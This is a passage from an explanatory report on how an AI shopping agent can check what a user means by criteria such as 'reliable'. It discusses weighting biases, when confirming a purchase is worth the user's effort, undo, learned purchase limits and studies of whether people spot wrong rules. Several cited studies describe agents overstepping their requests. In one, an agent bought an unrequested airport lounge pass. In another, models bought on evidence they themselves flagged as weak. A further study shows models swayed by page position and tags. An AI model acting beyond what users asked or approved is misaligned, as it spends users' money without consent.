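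In theory, a criterion should count for less when the options barely differ on it, but people don't reduce its weight enough. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that when people rated importance directly, how widely the options varied on a criterion didn't affect its weight. Weights from swing weighting and trade-off questions did change with that variation, but less than they should. Monat's 2009 review, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that adjustment averaged 0.34 in experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none.

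Monat shows how this can lead to a bad purchase. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 range over the full scale makes the cheapest car win easily, although it is no better than the others on anything else. Fully adjusting the weight for the narrow range would cut it to about 0.18, and the most expensive car, which is the best on everything else, would win. Fischer found an adjustment of 0.62 for swing weights, which would leave the weight on price at about 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win narrowly.

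Monat would fix the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst values the buyer can imagine, and let people say how important each criterion is as they usually do. Adding a 1,500-euro machine to the shop's range would then no longer change which machine wins. But the result still depends on the endpoints chosen, as the washing-machine table shows for repair scales that end at 50% and at 100%. Asking the buyer to weigh 90 euros against 13 points avoids the need for scales.

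For an expensive purchase or a rule it will reuse, the agent can ask in two ways and compare the answers. Suppose the user says they would pay 90 euros more for B, but later says that B's lower repair rate is worth 60 euros to them. The first answer implies more than 6.92 euros per point and the second implies 4.62. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, so the agent should show the user both answers and ask which they stand by. It can also reverse a swap by asking what repair rate A would need if it cost as much as B. Bhattacharjya and Kephart cite research in which people gave inconsistent answers to a swap and its reverse. Another check is to have the user choose between machines they have already adjusted to be equally attractive. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (2020), Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues had people adjust two medical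 projects in this way and also studied which one people choose when the two are equal. A user who picks the more reliable machine every time probably understated the value of reliability when matching them.

If the answers agree, the agent can be more confident in the choice. If they don't, the user has at least learned that the decision is close for them, which a single question would not have revealed.

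### Criteria that are not for sale

Some users may be offended if the agent asks how much cheaper a machine would have to be before they stopped caring about conditions at the factory. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call this a taboo trade-off, one that puts a money value on something people hold sacred. People in their experiments responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own values.

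People's reaction to a trade-off depends on which values it sets against each other. The Prindle Institute (2020) explains that a routine trade-off sets one secular value against another, such as price against repairs, while a tragic one sacrifices one sacred value for another. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A user could therefore refuse when an agent offers to drop the certificate to save 90 euros, but agree when it suggests donating the 90 euros to a workers' charity. This gives whoever writes the notice a good deal of influence over the answer.

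A simpler approach is to let the user declare that some criteria must be met, however much dropping them would save. People already set such limits for themselves. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives the example of people who don't eat meat and so never have to weigh the cost or taste of a steak. The agent can ask once whether the factory certificate is essential or a preference and, if the user says essential, never mention its price again.

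The agent should still report which options the limit rules out. It can say, "Requiring a factory certificate rules out A and D, and leaves B and C," which gives the user the facts without inviting them to compromise their principles. If B and C then sell out, the agent can report that no certified machine is available within the budget and offer to wait for one.

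## The case for confirming rarely

People delegate to save effort, and each check requires some effort from them. An agent that used every method described so far would restate its criteria, show the user a washing machine it was unsure about, preview its choice and then ask about the extra 90 euros. Answering all of these might take the user as much effort as buying the machine themselves.

Those who favour rare confirmation want the agent to act on sensible defaults, learn how much each person will let it do without asking, and use cancellations and returns to fix its mistakes. It would still confirm when it was seriously unsure or couldn't reverse the result. To decide when to confirm, the agent needs a way to estimate how useful a check would be.

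### The expected-value test

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It could fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. If *p* is that probability and *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, acting has an expected utility of

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

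The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. Suppose acting and doing nothing each score 1 when right and 0 when wrong, while asking always scores 0.8 because a question is a small nuisance. The program should then act if *p* is above 0.8, do nothing if it is below 0.2, and ask in between. If the user is busy with something else, an unwanted appointment is more annoying, so the threshold for acting rises.

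A shopping agent that has settled on a purchase can either buy now or check first. Let *p* be the chance that a distortion has led it to the wrong product, *L* the resulting loss, *c* the chance that checking would catch the mistake, and *k* the cost of the check. Buying now has an expected cost of *pL*. Checking costs *k*, and the mistake still gets through with probability 1 − *c*, for a total of *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

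*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Horvitz's formulas have no separate term for *c*, but one is useful here because a user can look at a bad rule and still approve it. The table assumes that a check takes two minutes and that the user values this time at 0.50 euros.

| Purchase | Chance of a distortion | Loss (euros) | Chance of catching it | Value of checking (euros) | Confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 0.1 | 90 | 0.5 | 4.50 | Yes |
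| Detergent | 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | No |
| Washing machine, inattentive user | 0.1 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | No |

These inputs are guesses, but the result for the washing machine doesn't depend much on them. With an attentive user, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a distortion exceeds 1.1%. The low threshold helps because an agent that has misread "reliable" may greatly underestimate that chance. For detergent, the chance would have to exceed 12.5%.

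The test also applies to a rule. If the agent will buy detergent every month for a year, a wrong rule could cost the user 96 euros, and one check at the start is worth 4.80 euros. So the agent should confirm the rule once and then place the monthly orders without asking again.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the test to language models with a fixed penalty per question, much as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did for household tasks. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was high. In one guessing game, at the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0.

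### Saving the user's attention

A 50% chance of catching a mistake is plausible, and may be too high. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven actions. An unrequested lounge pass is also easier to spot than a star rating used in place of a repair rate.

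Frequent checks may lower that chance further. Suppose the agent confirms 20 purchases as small as the detergent before it gets to the washing machine, and each confirmation lowers the user's chance of catching the next mistake by two percentage points. The chance falls from 50% to 10%, which reduces the value of checking the washing machine from 4.50 euros to 0.90. The 20 small checks also cost 10 euros of the user's time and prevented only about 5 euros of expected losses.

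The rate of decline is invented, but Turan (2026) found the same pattern in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In a simulation with a reviewer who tires, checking everything was less safe than checking a selection.

Capping the number of questions can protect the user's attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customers, with a limit of one to three questions per task. This cut the burden on the customer by 36% to 73% compared with unlimited questions. The measure of burden also included how hard each question was to read and whether it was worth asking. A version of Dong and colleagues' method, tested without a cap, didn't reduce the burden at all.

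The agents with a limit on questions kept 86% to 94% of their task scores, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. They kept only 49% to 80% of what the questions added. In the shopping tasks, the opening request left out about seven requirements on average, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. The agents' main problem in those tasks was failing to ask about things that mattered.

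Agents can also avoid many questions by looking up the answers. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in databases, policies and similar sources, while the other 10.9% had to come from the user. An airline customer who wants a "later" flight has to say how much later, but shouldn't have to supply a ticket number that the agent can find. For the washing machine, the agent can look up repair surveys and lists of certified factories, but only the user can say whether a machine that tangles the laundry counts as unreliable.

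The agent can also skip asking about facts that wouldn't change the purchase. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes such facts as controls when it tests agents' questions.

### Defaults and undo

Amazon already sells things this way. A Prime subscriber chooses a product, sets a target price and ticks a box marked "Auto Buy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, the shopping assistant then checks the price every 30 minutes. If the price reaches the target, the assistant orders the product with the customer's default card and address and notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel the order. The instruction stays active for up to six months. Amazon has since renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping and was still advertising auto-buy in November (Amazon, 2026).

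One confirmation can therefore cover half a year of price checks. This works because the customer has picked the exact product and the software only has to compare two numbers. Amazon is more cautious with some other automated tasks. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon's "Scheduled Actions" can add items to a cart for the customer to review before paying. This is close to Horvitz's advice that a program in doubt should do less, but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week.

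Undo lowers the loss in the expected-value test. If the user notices a mistake in time with probability *n*, and undoing it costs *r*, the expected loss from the mistake is

*nr* + (1 − *n*)*L*

Suppose returning a washing machine costs the user 5 euros' worth of trouble. If the agent has ordered the wrong colour, the user has a 95% chance of noticing in time, and the expected loss falls from 90 euros to 9.25. Checking is then worth 0.46 euros, slightly less than it costs, so the agent can order without checking. If the agent has instead ordered a machine with a high repair rate, the chance of noticing within the return period might be 5%. The expected loss is still 85.75 euros, and checking is worth 4.29. The same returns policy therefore gives the user almost no protection against a wrong proxy.

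Even when the user does notice, a refund rarely puts everything back as it was. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent who acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A delivered washing machine fails the last two, since the shop has to accept the return and has already sent a van. The courier may also have taken the old machine away. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn that a refund alone doesn't show that the consequences are limited.

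They also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 outside the safest class, which covers actions such as fetching a web page, 115 went into the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the authors reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75, usually disagreeing because they thought the tool's actions were harder to reverse.

Few designers have built undo into their agents so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27, and even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects such as payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a completed payment as irreversible and proposes that the interface label it as such, so that users don't rely on an undo button that can't get their money back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action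 is to repair, the more review it should get beforehand.

### Learning when the agent may buy

The expected-value test uses one fixed value for the burden of a check, but people differ in how much they mind being asked and how much risk they will accept. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Ryotaro Shimizu, Sai HtaungKham and Mo Fan of ZOZO Research studied whether an agent could learn these differences from examples.

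The researchers began with shopping and hotel scenarios based on real reviews. In the most favourable version of each, the product suited the customer's taste, the product information settled their main concern, the price was normal, they could return the item, and there was no hurry. The other versions usually changed one of these factors, for example by making the sale final or removing the information about fit, and a few changed two or more. This produced 270 cases, 180 about fashion and 90 about hotels.

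Fifteen people played the customer and chose one of three options for the agent: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One person judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each. Even in the most favourable cases, 37 of the 63 answers withheld automatic purchase, with 33 choosing "confirm first" and four choosing "don't buy". This weakens the case for confirming rarely, because these cases gave the least cause for concern.

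The researchers also ran 16 language models on the scenarios, with instructions ranging from asking whenever in doubt to "just buy the best match". With the most cautious instruction, every model held back when the product information was missing or contradictory. With the most permissive one, they held back only about 60% of the time in the fashion cases. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. Yet the models almost never bought anything priced 20% above the customer's stated limit. A numerical limit seems a much safer default than an instruction to use good judgement.

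To learn each person's limit, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to that person's answers, using the factors in each case to predict whether they would allow an automatic purchase. With 30 to 40 answers per person, median accuracy on cases the model hadn't seen was 0.79, and accuracy for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

How good 0.79 is depends on the alternative. In a related comparison, always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time, the best single combination of model and instruction was right 72% of the time, and one version of the learned limit reached 82%. The improvement is moderate, and at 0.79 the agent would still misjudge about one case in five.

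The learned limit didn't carry over from fashion to hotels or back. Its accuracy was 0.83 to 0.91 in the domain it was learned from but 0.31 to 0.32 in the other, about the same as guessing at random among three answers. This test covered only one person, who judged all 270 cases. Still, people allowed automatic purchase in 50% of the hotel answers and 25% of the fashion answers, so it would be rash to assume that one limit fits both.

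This limits where learning is worth the user's time. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 40 answers take 20 minutes, or 5 euros' worth of time at the rate used above. The answers would have to spare the user ten confirmations to make up for that. Someone who often buys clothes might reach ten in a few months, but hardly anyone would reach it buying washing machines.

### An evidence check and policy cards

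Shimizu and colleagues tried two ways of restraining the models. The first was a separate, cheaper model that read the product information and judged whether it resolved the customer's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to confirm. With the most permissive instruction, this led to 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had confirmed every purchase, and stopped all the automatic purchases based on weak evidence. Relying on the shopping model's own assessment of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of them.

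Those results come from simplified conditions. The researchers planted the gaps in the evidence, which made them easier to find than gaps on a real product page, and applied the check to decisions the models had already made. The check also doesn't account for price or whether the customer can return the item.

The second method was a policy card, a short list of rules generated from a person's answers by a fixed template. A rule might require the agent to confirm before buying a non-returnable item. Without cards, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed it. Cards lowered this rate for every model, to between 11% and 48%. But the models also failed to buy in 36% of the cases where the person would have let them, up from 15% without cards. Each card came from the same cases used to test it, so the results measure how well models follow a card,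 not how well it would work on new purchases.

The study's participants were playing customers and had no money at stake. They came from the researchers' own network, and two of them were authors, although the main results held without those two. Agreement between participants was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, because one person's answers wouldn't predict their others if the disagreement were pure noise. That is reasonable, but no participant judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how stable each person's limit is.

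### Permission to buy doesn't define "reliable"

Shimizu and colleagues' method learns when the agent may buy, but not what the user means by "reliable". An agent can be right about when it may buy and still misread "reliable".

Suppose an agent has correctly learned that a user allows automatic purchases under 550 euros if the item is returnable and the evidence shows it is reliable. Machine A costs 430 euros, the shop accepts returns, and the page shows 4.6 stars. If the agent takes stars as evidence of reliability, all three conditions appear to hold, and it buys a machine with a 22% repair rate. A separate evidence check would help only if it required better evidence than stars.

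To learn "reliable" in the same way, the agent would have to ask the user to judge 30 or 40 washing machines. These would be a long series of borderline cases, so the agent would be confirming often. The user's past shoe purchases also provide little evidence of which washing machine they want.

### Who confirms the learned limit?

A learned limit is a rule the user has never approved, and they may not know it exists until the agent buys something they would have wanted to see first. Policy cards could partly solve this, because the agent could show the user a card and let them correct it. One approval could then cover many purchases. Shimizu and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they agreed with their cards, so it is unknown whether people would recognise their own limits in them.

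Having users write the rules themselves doesn't solve the problem either. Yan asked 35 participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The agent then had to ask them about most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond their instructions. This favours learning from people's judgements of particular cases, which at least distinguish one purchase from another. It also suggests that many people want to be asked, even if they don't examine the requests closely.

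### Mistakes the user never notices

Undo works only if someone notices the mistake, and an agent that learns from cancellations and returns can become more likely to repeat a mistake that no one notices. If the user keeps machine A, the agent may record the purchase as a success and give star ratings more weight next time. LookOut also learned by watching, but it could soon detect whether the user had opened the calendar. The owner of machine A may not need a repair until year three, long after the return period ends.

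The agent can reduce this problem by looking for the mistake itself. After placing the order, it could do the same reruns as for a choice preview and contact the user only if another measure of reliability picks a different machine:

> I ordered machine A because of its star rating. Machine B would have been the better choice based on repairs. You can cancel for free until tomorrow evening.

For detergent, the rerun would usually find nothing worth mentioning, so the user wouldn't hear about it. For the washing machine, the agent could have run it just as easily before ordering, when changing the choice would have caused the user no trouble.

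## Which methods expose a wrong rule

A check is worth the user's time only if it can reveal a mistake. The expected-value test uses a single number, *c*, for the chance that a check will reveal one, but that chance depends on the agent's method and the kind of mistake.

The table below works this out for the washing machine example by analysis rather than measurement. For brevity, it leaves out certificates, so the user wants the cheapest machine that costs at most 550 euros and has a repair rate of at most 10%, which is B. Each row differs from these criteria in one way.

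| Distortion | Restatement | Borderline or distinguishing case | Choice preview | Trade-off notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy: at least 4.3 stars, so the agent picks A | Yes, if it names the stars and the user knows they say little about repairs | Yes, if the agent has thought of repairs as another reading | Yes, if it gives A's repair rate | No. A has more stars than B or C and costs less, so the agent sees no conflict |
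| Wrong threshold: repair rate up to 25%, so the agent picks A | Sometimes. The user sees "25%" but may not know that this is high | Yes. The user can reject a machine at 22% | Yes today, because A's 22% is on display. No if A sells out | Often. It puts a price on going from 22% to 9% |
| Missing criterion: B is too wide for the user's kitchen | Rarely. The user has to notice an omission | Sometimes, if the description gives the width | Sometimes, if it gives the width | No. The agent can't price a criterion it doesn't have |
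| Wrong weight: the user would pay 25 euros more for C | Sometimes. "Then the cheapest" sounds harmless without figures | Rarely. B and C can both be reliable | Yes, if it shows C as the runner-up | Yes. It asks whether three points are worth 25 euros |
| Stated rule not followed: the agent picks A for its stars | No. The words are correct | No. The answers are about the user's meaning | Yes, if it runs the real selection | No, if the agent works from the stated rule |

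Most of these answers depend on a condition that differs from column to column, so an agent may gain more by combining two methods than by applying one more thoroughly. Missing criteria are the hardest to catch because every method that can reveal them depends partly on luck. A plain question, such as "Is there anything else the machine has to do or fit?", might catch them better than any of the four methods.

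The table also relies on the assumption that users read what they see and judge it correctly. Most experiments that test this assumption come from programming, where researchers can tell exactly when a rule is wrong.

### FlashProg: paraphrases and questions

Software that infers a program from a few examples may choose the wrong one, because many programs can fit the examples. An agent may similarly misread a criterion such as "reliable". *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) presents FlashProg, a system built to compare two ways of correcting this error.

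FlashProg offered two methods. The first, a form of restatement, paraphrased its program in English and listed alternatives for each part. The second ran several candidate programs on the user's own file and asked about the first place where their outputs differed. When extracting authors from a bibliography, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing.

In the study, 29 people extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. They used a basic interface for one file, the same interface with paraphrases for another, and the same interface with questions for the third. The researchers had chosen in advance 31 places in the output that needed attention, and they counted the errors there.

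People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with the paraphrases, but that difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the questions and the paraphrases, so these results don't show that the questions work better. Neither method measurably changed how long people took.

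The methods differed much more in how many people chose to use them. When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, but only 45% used the paraphrased program, even though FlashProg opened its panel automatically. Of the 13 people who used the paraphrased program, nine didn't report using the lists of alternatives. Participants rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the paraphrases 4.2. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have reduced errors simply because people spent longer looking at the screen.

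More than 50 other people started the study and gave up. Those who finished may have been unusually patient, so a typical shopper could well ignore a paraphrase even more often.

### Socrates: choosing between described behaviours

In more recent work, the system asks the user about a program's general behaviour instead of one output at a time. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but she is also the only person smiling in it, so a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling fits equally well.

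Their system, Socrates, finds out which program she wants as follows.

1. It starts with a set of candidate programs that all fit the user's examples.
2. It works out conditions under which pairs of programs would behave differently, and picks a short condition that separates as many pairs as possible.
3. It groups the programs by what they would do under that condition, and merges the groups until there are at most four of roughly equal size.
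4. It finds a short description that distinguishes each group from the others, and a language model turns the condition and the descriptions into a multiple-choice question.
5. The user picks an answer, Socrates discards the other groups, and the process repeats until all the remaining programs behave alike.

For Alice, Socrates describes an imaginary photo in which she is blonde and smiling but isn't on the far left. One of the other two people is smiling and the other is blonde. Socrates asks whose face should stay visible, and the answer "only Alice" rules out the programs that look for smiles or blonde hair.

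APEL chose its questions by information gain, which averages over the possible answers. Socrates plans for the least helpful answer. If *H* is the set of candidates and *Hᵢ* is the group that matches answer *i*, the "disambiguation power" of a question *Q* is

*DP(Q)* = 1 − maxᵢ |*Hᵢ*| / |*H*|

Suppose an agent has ten candidate rules for "reliable". Five would accept machine A but not C, three would accept C but not A, and two would accept both. A question about A and C then has a disambiguation power of 0.5, because even the least informative answer removes half the rules. Socrates also subtracts a penalty for complicated wording from this score. Simple wording competes with disambiguation power. When Socrates could use any condition that separated two programs, its questions became shorter but it needed about twice as many.

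Barnaby and colleagues recruited 18 computer science students to see whether people could answer such questions. For some tasks, the students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates. For others, they labelled concrete inputs by producing the correct output for a particular table or data file, or by selecting the right objects in an image.

| Type of task | Correct with multiple choice | Correct when labelling | Seconds per answer, multiple choice | Seconds per answer, labelling |
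|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Nested data files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was highly significant. The difference in time was significant only for tables, where labelling involved a lot of typing.

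In a separate test with perfect answers instead of human ones, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 benchmark tasks. Older methods found it in about 77% of the table and data-file tasks and 85.5% of the image tasks. They failed mostly because they compared programs only on a fixed set of inputs. Once the remaining programs agreed on all of those inputs, the methods picked one at random, and that program could behave differently on new data. An agent that tests its rule only on the machines in stock today has the same weakness.

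The perfect score is weak evidence of how Socrates would perform with real users. The intended program was always among the candidates, and Socrates permanently discards a group of candidates after one answer. It needed at least four questions on average. If people answer each question correctly 88.5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will answer four in a row correctly only about 61% of the time. A shopping agent would do better to combine questions like these with APEL's method of lowering the probability of a reading instead of deleting it.

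### Picking an answer, producing one and reading a rule

Questions about particular outputs helped FlashProg's users, while the students in the Socrates study often got them wrong. But FlashProg's users only had to pick from outputs on the screen, and the students had to produce the output themselves. Perhaps picking from a few described outcomes is easier than producing an answer for a complicated case or reading a rule.

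The evidence is better for the comparison between multiple choice and producing an answer. Lucky guesses must explain some of the advantage of multiple choice, but not much. If every question had four options and students who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 85% must have known it. Even with two options, the figure would be 77%, still well above the 64.1% for labelling.

The differences between tasks complicate the explanation, though. The gap was smallest in the table tasks, where labelling took longest, but it should have been biggest there if the work of producing an output caused the errors. The biggest gaps were in the image tasks, where labelling was quick but students had to spot details such as a bicycle half hidden in the background. The multiple-choice questions described the scene in words, so students didn't have to spot these details. Part of the benefit therefore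 came from a clear description of the case, and the study can't separate that from the benefit of picking an answer. This is a reason for a shopping agent to write "22% need a repair within five years" instead of sending the user to a product page to find that figure.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, found that producing examples doesn't help people judge a rule much either. They showed 55 people rules for a robot in a simple game and asked whether any robot that followed them was sure to win. Some participants had to back up each answer by drawing paths for the robot. They were right 66% of the time, or 67% if the software told them when a path broke the rules. People who drew nothing were right 62% of the time, which wasn't significantly different.

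It is harder to show that picking beats reading a rule. An earlier study with a similar game, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), suggests that reading rules is difficult. Its 62 participants were given rules as formulas, English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which averaged 45% with three possible answers. They tended to call rules valid, and were wrong more often than right about rules that would have let the robots' team lose. To avoid this bias, Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several rules is valid. They also recommend showing examples of what each rule allows, but they didn't test either suggestion.

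On the other side, the FlashProg study found no significant difference between questions and paraphrases, and a more recent system relies on restatement. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which translates code into plain English, mostly by fixed rules, and highlights lines that may not match what the user asked for. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. The system did better than one that asks clarifying questions before writing code and one that asks users to judge test cases.

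This is the best evidence so far that a careful restatement can beat examples, but the system does more than restate. It also checks parts of the code automatically and asks a specific question about each highlighted line. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or add a comment, which is close to picking from a few options and doesn't require reading the whole rule.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at how many errors a restatement could reveal in principle. Two experienced programmers examined 394 bugs in code from two models and judged that 325 were visible in the English version. Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice, as an agent does with "reliable". The programmers already knew which tests had failed, so a user who has to find the errors unaided will see fewer.

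How well highlighting works depends on whether people act on it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that flags suspicious steps in a data-analysis agent's work, explains each warning and suggests revisions. In a study of 15 people, those who used it took 17 minutes on average to finish their tasks, 35% and 9% less than the two comparison groups. They also felt more confident about the results, but neither speed nor confidence shows that they caught more mistakes.

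Taken together, the studies give fairly good support for letting people pick an answer instead of producing one, and much weaker support for preferring that to a specific, well-written restatement. For the washing machine, an agent could use both by describing two machines and attaching a rule to each possible answer:

> One machine averages 4.6 stars, and 22% of units need a repair within five years. Another averages 4.2 stars, and 6% of units do. Would you call only the first reliable, only the second, both, or neither?

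If the user replies "Only the second", the agent should stop using stars. It can then state the corrected rule in a sentence so the user sees the new measure and its limit.

Multiple choice works less well when the right answer isn't on the list. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a system that groups possible readings of a database request and lets people choose between the groups. Participants completed 84.4% of the tasks, but 7 of the 12 struggled in at least one task because they couldn't find their own reading among the options. People also found it hard to explain how groups differed when the only difference was one subtle filter.

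### Do people find planted errors?

The most direct test is to give people a rule that is known to be wrong and see whether they object. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with a line of code that a language model had written to check the function's result. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct checks but caught only 49.0% of the wrong ones. The second figure is very close to the 50% chance of catching a mistake assumed earlier for an attentive user, even though the programmers had relevant training.

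In one task, the function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The wrong check did not remove the duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct check accepted it. Yet an example makes the error easy to see. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the wrong check requires two.

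Explaining the checks in English didn't help overall. Even explanations that matched the code exactly made no significant difference compared with none. Explanations that left out a condition led to lower accuracy than exact ones. People given these incomplete explanations were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people given no explanation. A loose restatement such as "well-reviewed machines from certified makers" also omits conditions, so a user might judge the agent's rule better without it.

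A follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud helps explain these results. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a check to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. People seldom look for a counterexample to a rule that seems fine, so the agent should supply one.

The same programmers did best when they could compare the check with the function's description one condition at a time. One noticed straight away that a check had left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The table's entry for missing criteria is "rarely", but this suggests that people can find an omission when they have a full list to compare with. Shoppers don't usually have one, but an agent could show its criteria next to a standard checklist for washing machines, with items such as width,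 capacity and noise.

Kaufman and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation, so their study doesn't show whether test cases or previews would have caught more errors. The checks also came from GPT-3.5, an old model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compares ways of querying a database. The main question it leaves open is whether users notice a wrong query when nothing signals the error. It proposes planting such errors and measuring how often the users of each interface find them. Nobody appears to have run this test on a shopping agent's criteria.

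### Why "ethical" is harder to test

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what a program or robot was supposed to do, then counted how often they judged it correctly. This method works for a repair rate if the user has a limit in mind, but not for a user who has never considered whether a parent company's certificate makes a washing machine ethical. Such a user may pick "factory only" from a list because it sounds stricter, then drop it on learning that only two machines qualify, so there is no fixed answer to score against.

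Shoppers also differ from the students and programmers, who had training in spotting exact differences and had agreed to spend up to an hour doing so. Shoppers have their own money at stake, which could make them more careful, but they may be reading on a phone with other things to do.

A useful experiment would recruit people who are about to buy a washing machine and have them judge a range of machines twice, a week apart, with full information about each. Only the judgements that stayed the same would count as what the person meant. The agent would then use one of the four methods to show some people a rule with one planted distortion and others a correct rule. Including correct rules would reveal whether a method helps people spot errors or just makes them reject every rule.

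Such a study would have to be much larger than the ones so far. If each person sees one planted error, distinguishing a method that catches 65% of errors from one that catches 50% would take about 170 people per method, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Testing all four methods would take nearly 700 people, plus those shown a correct rule.

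## Whether the agent follows the criteria it showed

Suppose the check has worked. The user has learned that star ratings are a poor guide to repairs, and the agent now shows the correct rule, which is to choose the cheapest machine with a repair rate of at most 10%, a certificate for the factory itself, and a price of at most 550 euros. The user approves the rule. How well they can predict from it which machine they will get depends on what makes the selection.

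In one design, ordinary code makes the choice. It reads each machine's price, repair rate and certificate from a table, discards the machines that fail the criteria and sorts the rest by price. The stated rule is then the rule in use, as long as the table is accurate and the developer shows the user the rule the code runs.

In the other design, the approved rule goes into a language model's instructions as text. The model reads it along with the product pages and names a machine. A badge or a place at the top of the page can then influence the model's choice along with the rule.

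### What moves a model's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured such influences in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows. In each trial, the researchers shuffled the products, put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four of them, an "Overall Pick" tag on another, and a low-stock tag on yet another. They also randomly varied every price, rating and review count. If a model chose a product more often when it was in the top row, the product's quality couldn't be the reason.

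The researchers expressed each influence as a price change. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after an improvement without making the model less likely to choose the product, or how much the seller would have to cut it to offset a "Sponsored" tag.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | +113% | +91% | +17% |
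| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was about as likely to choose a product at 400 euros in the second row as the same product at 850 euros in the first.

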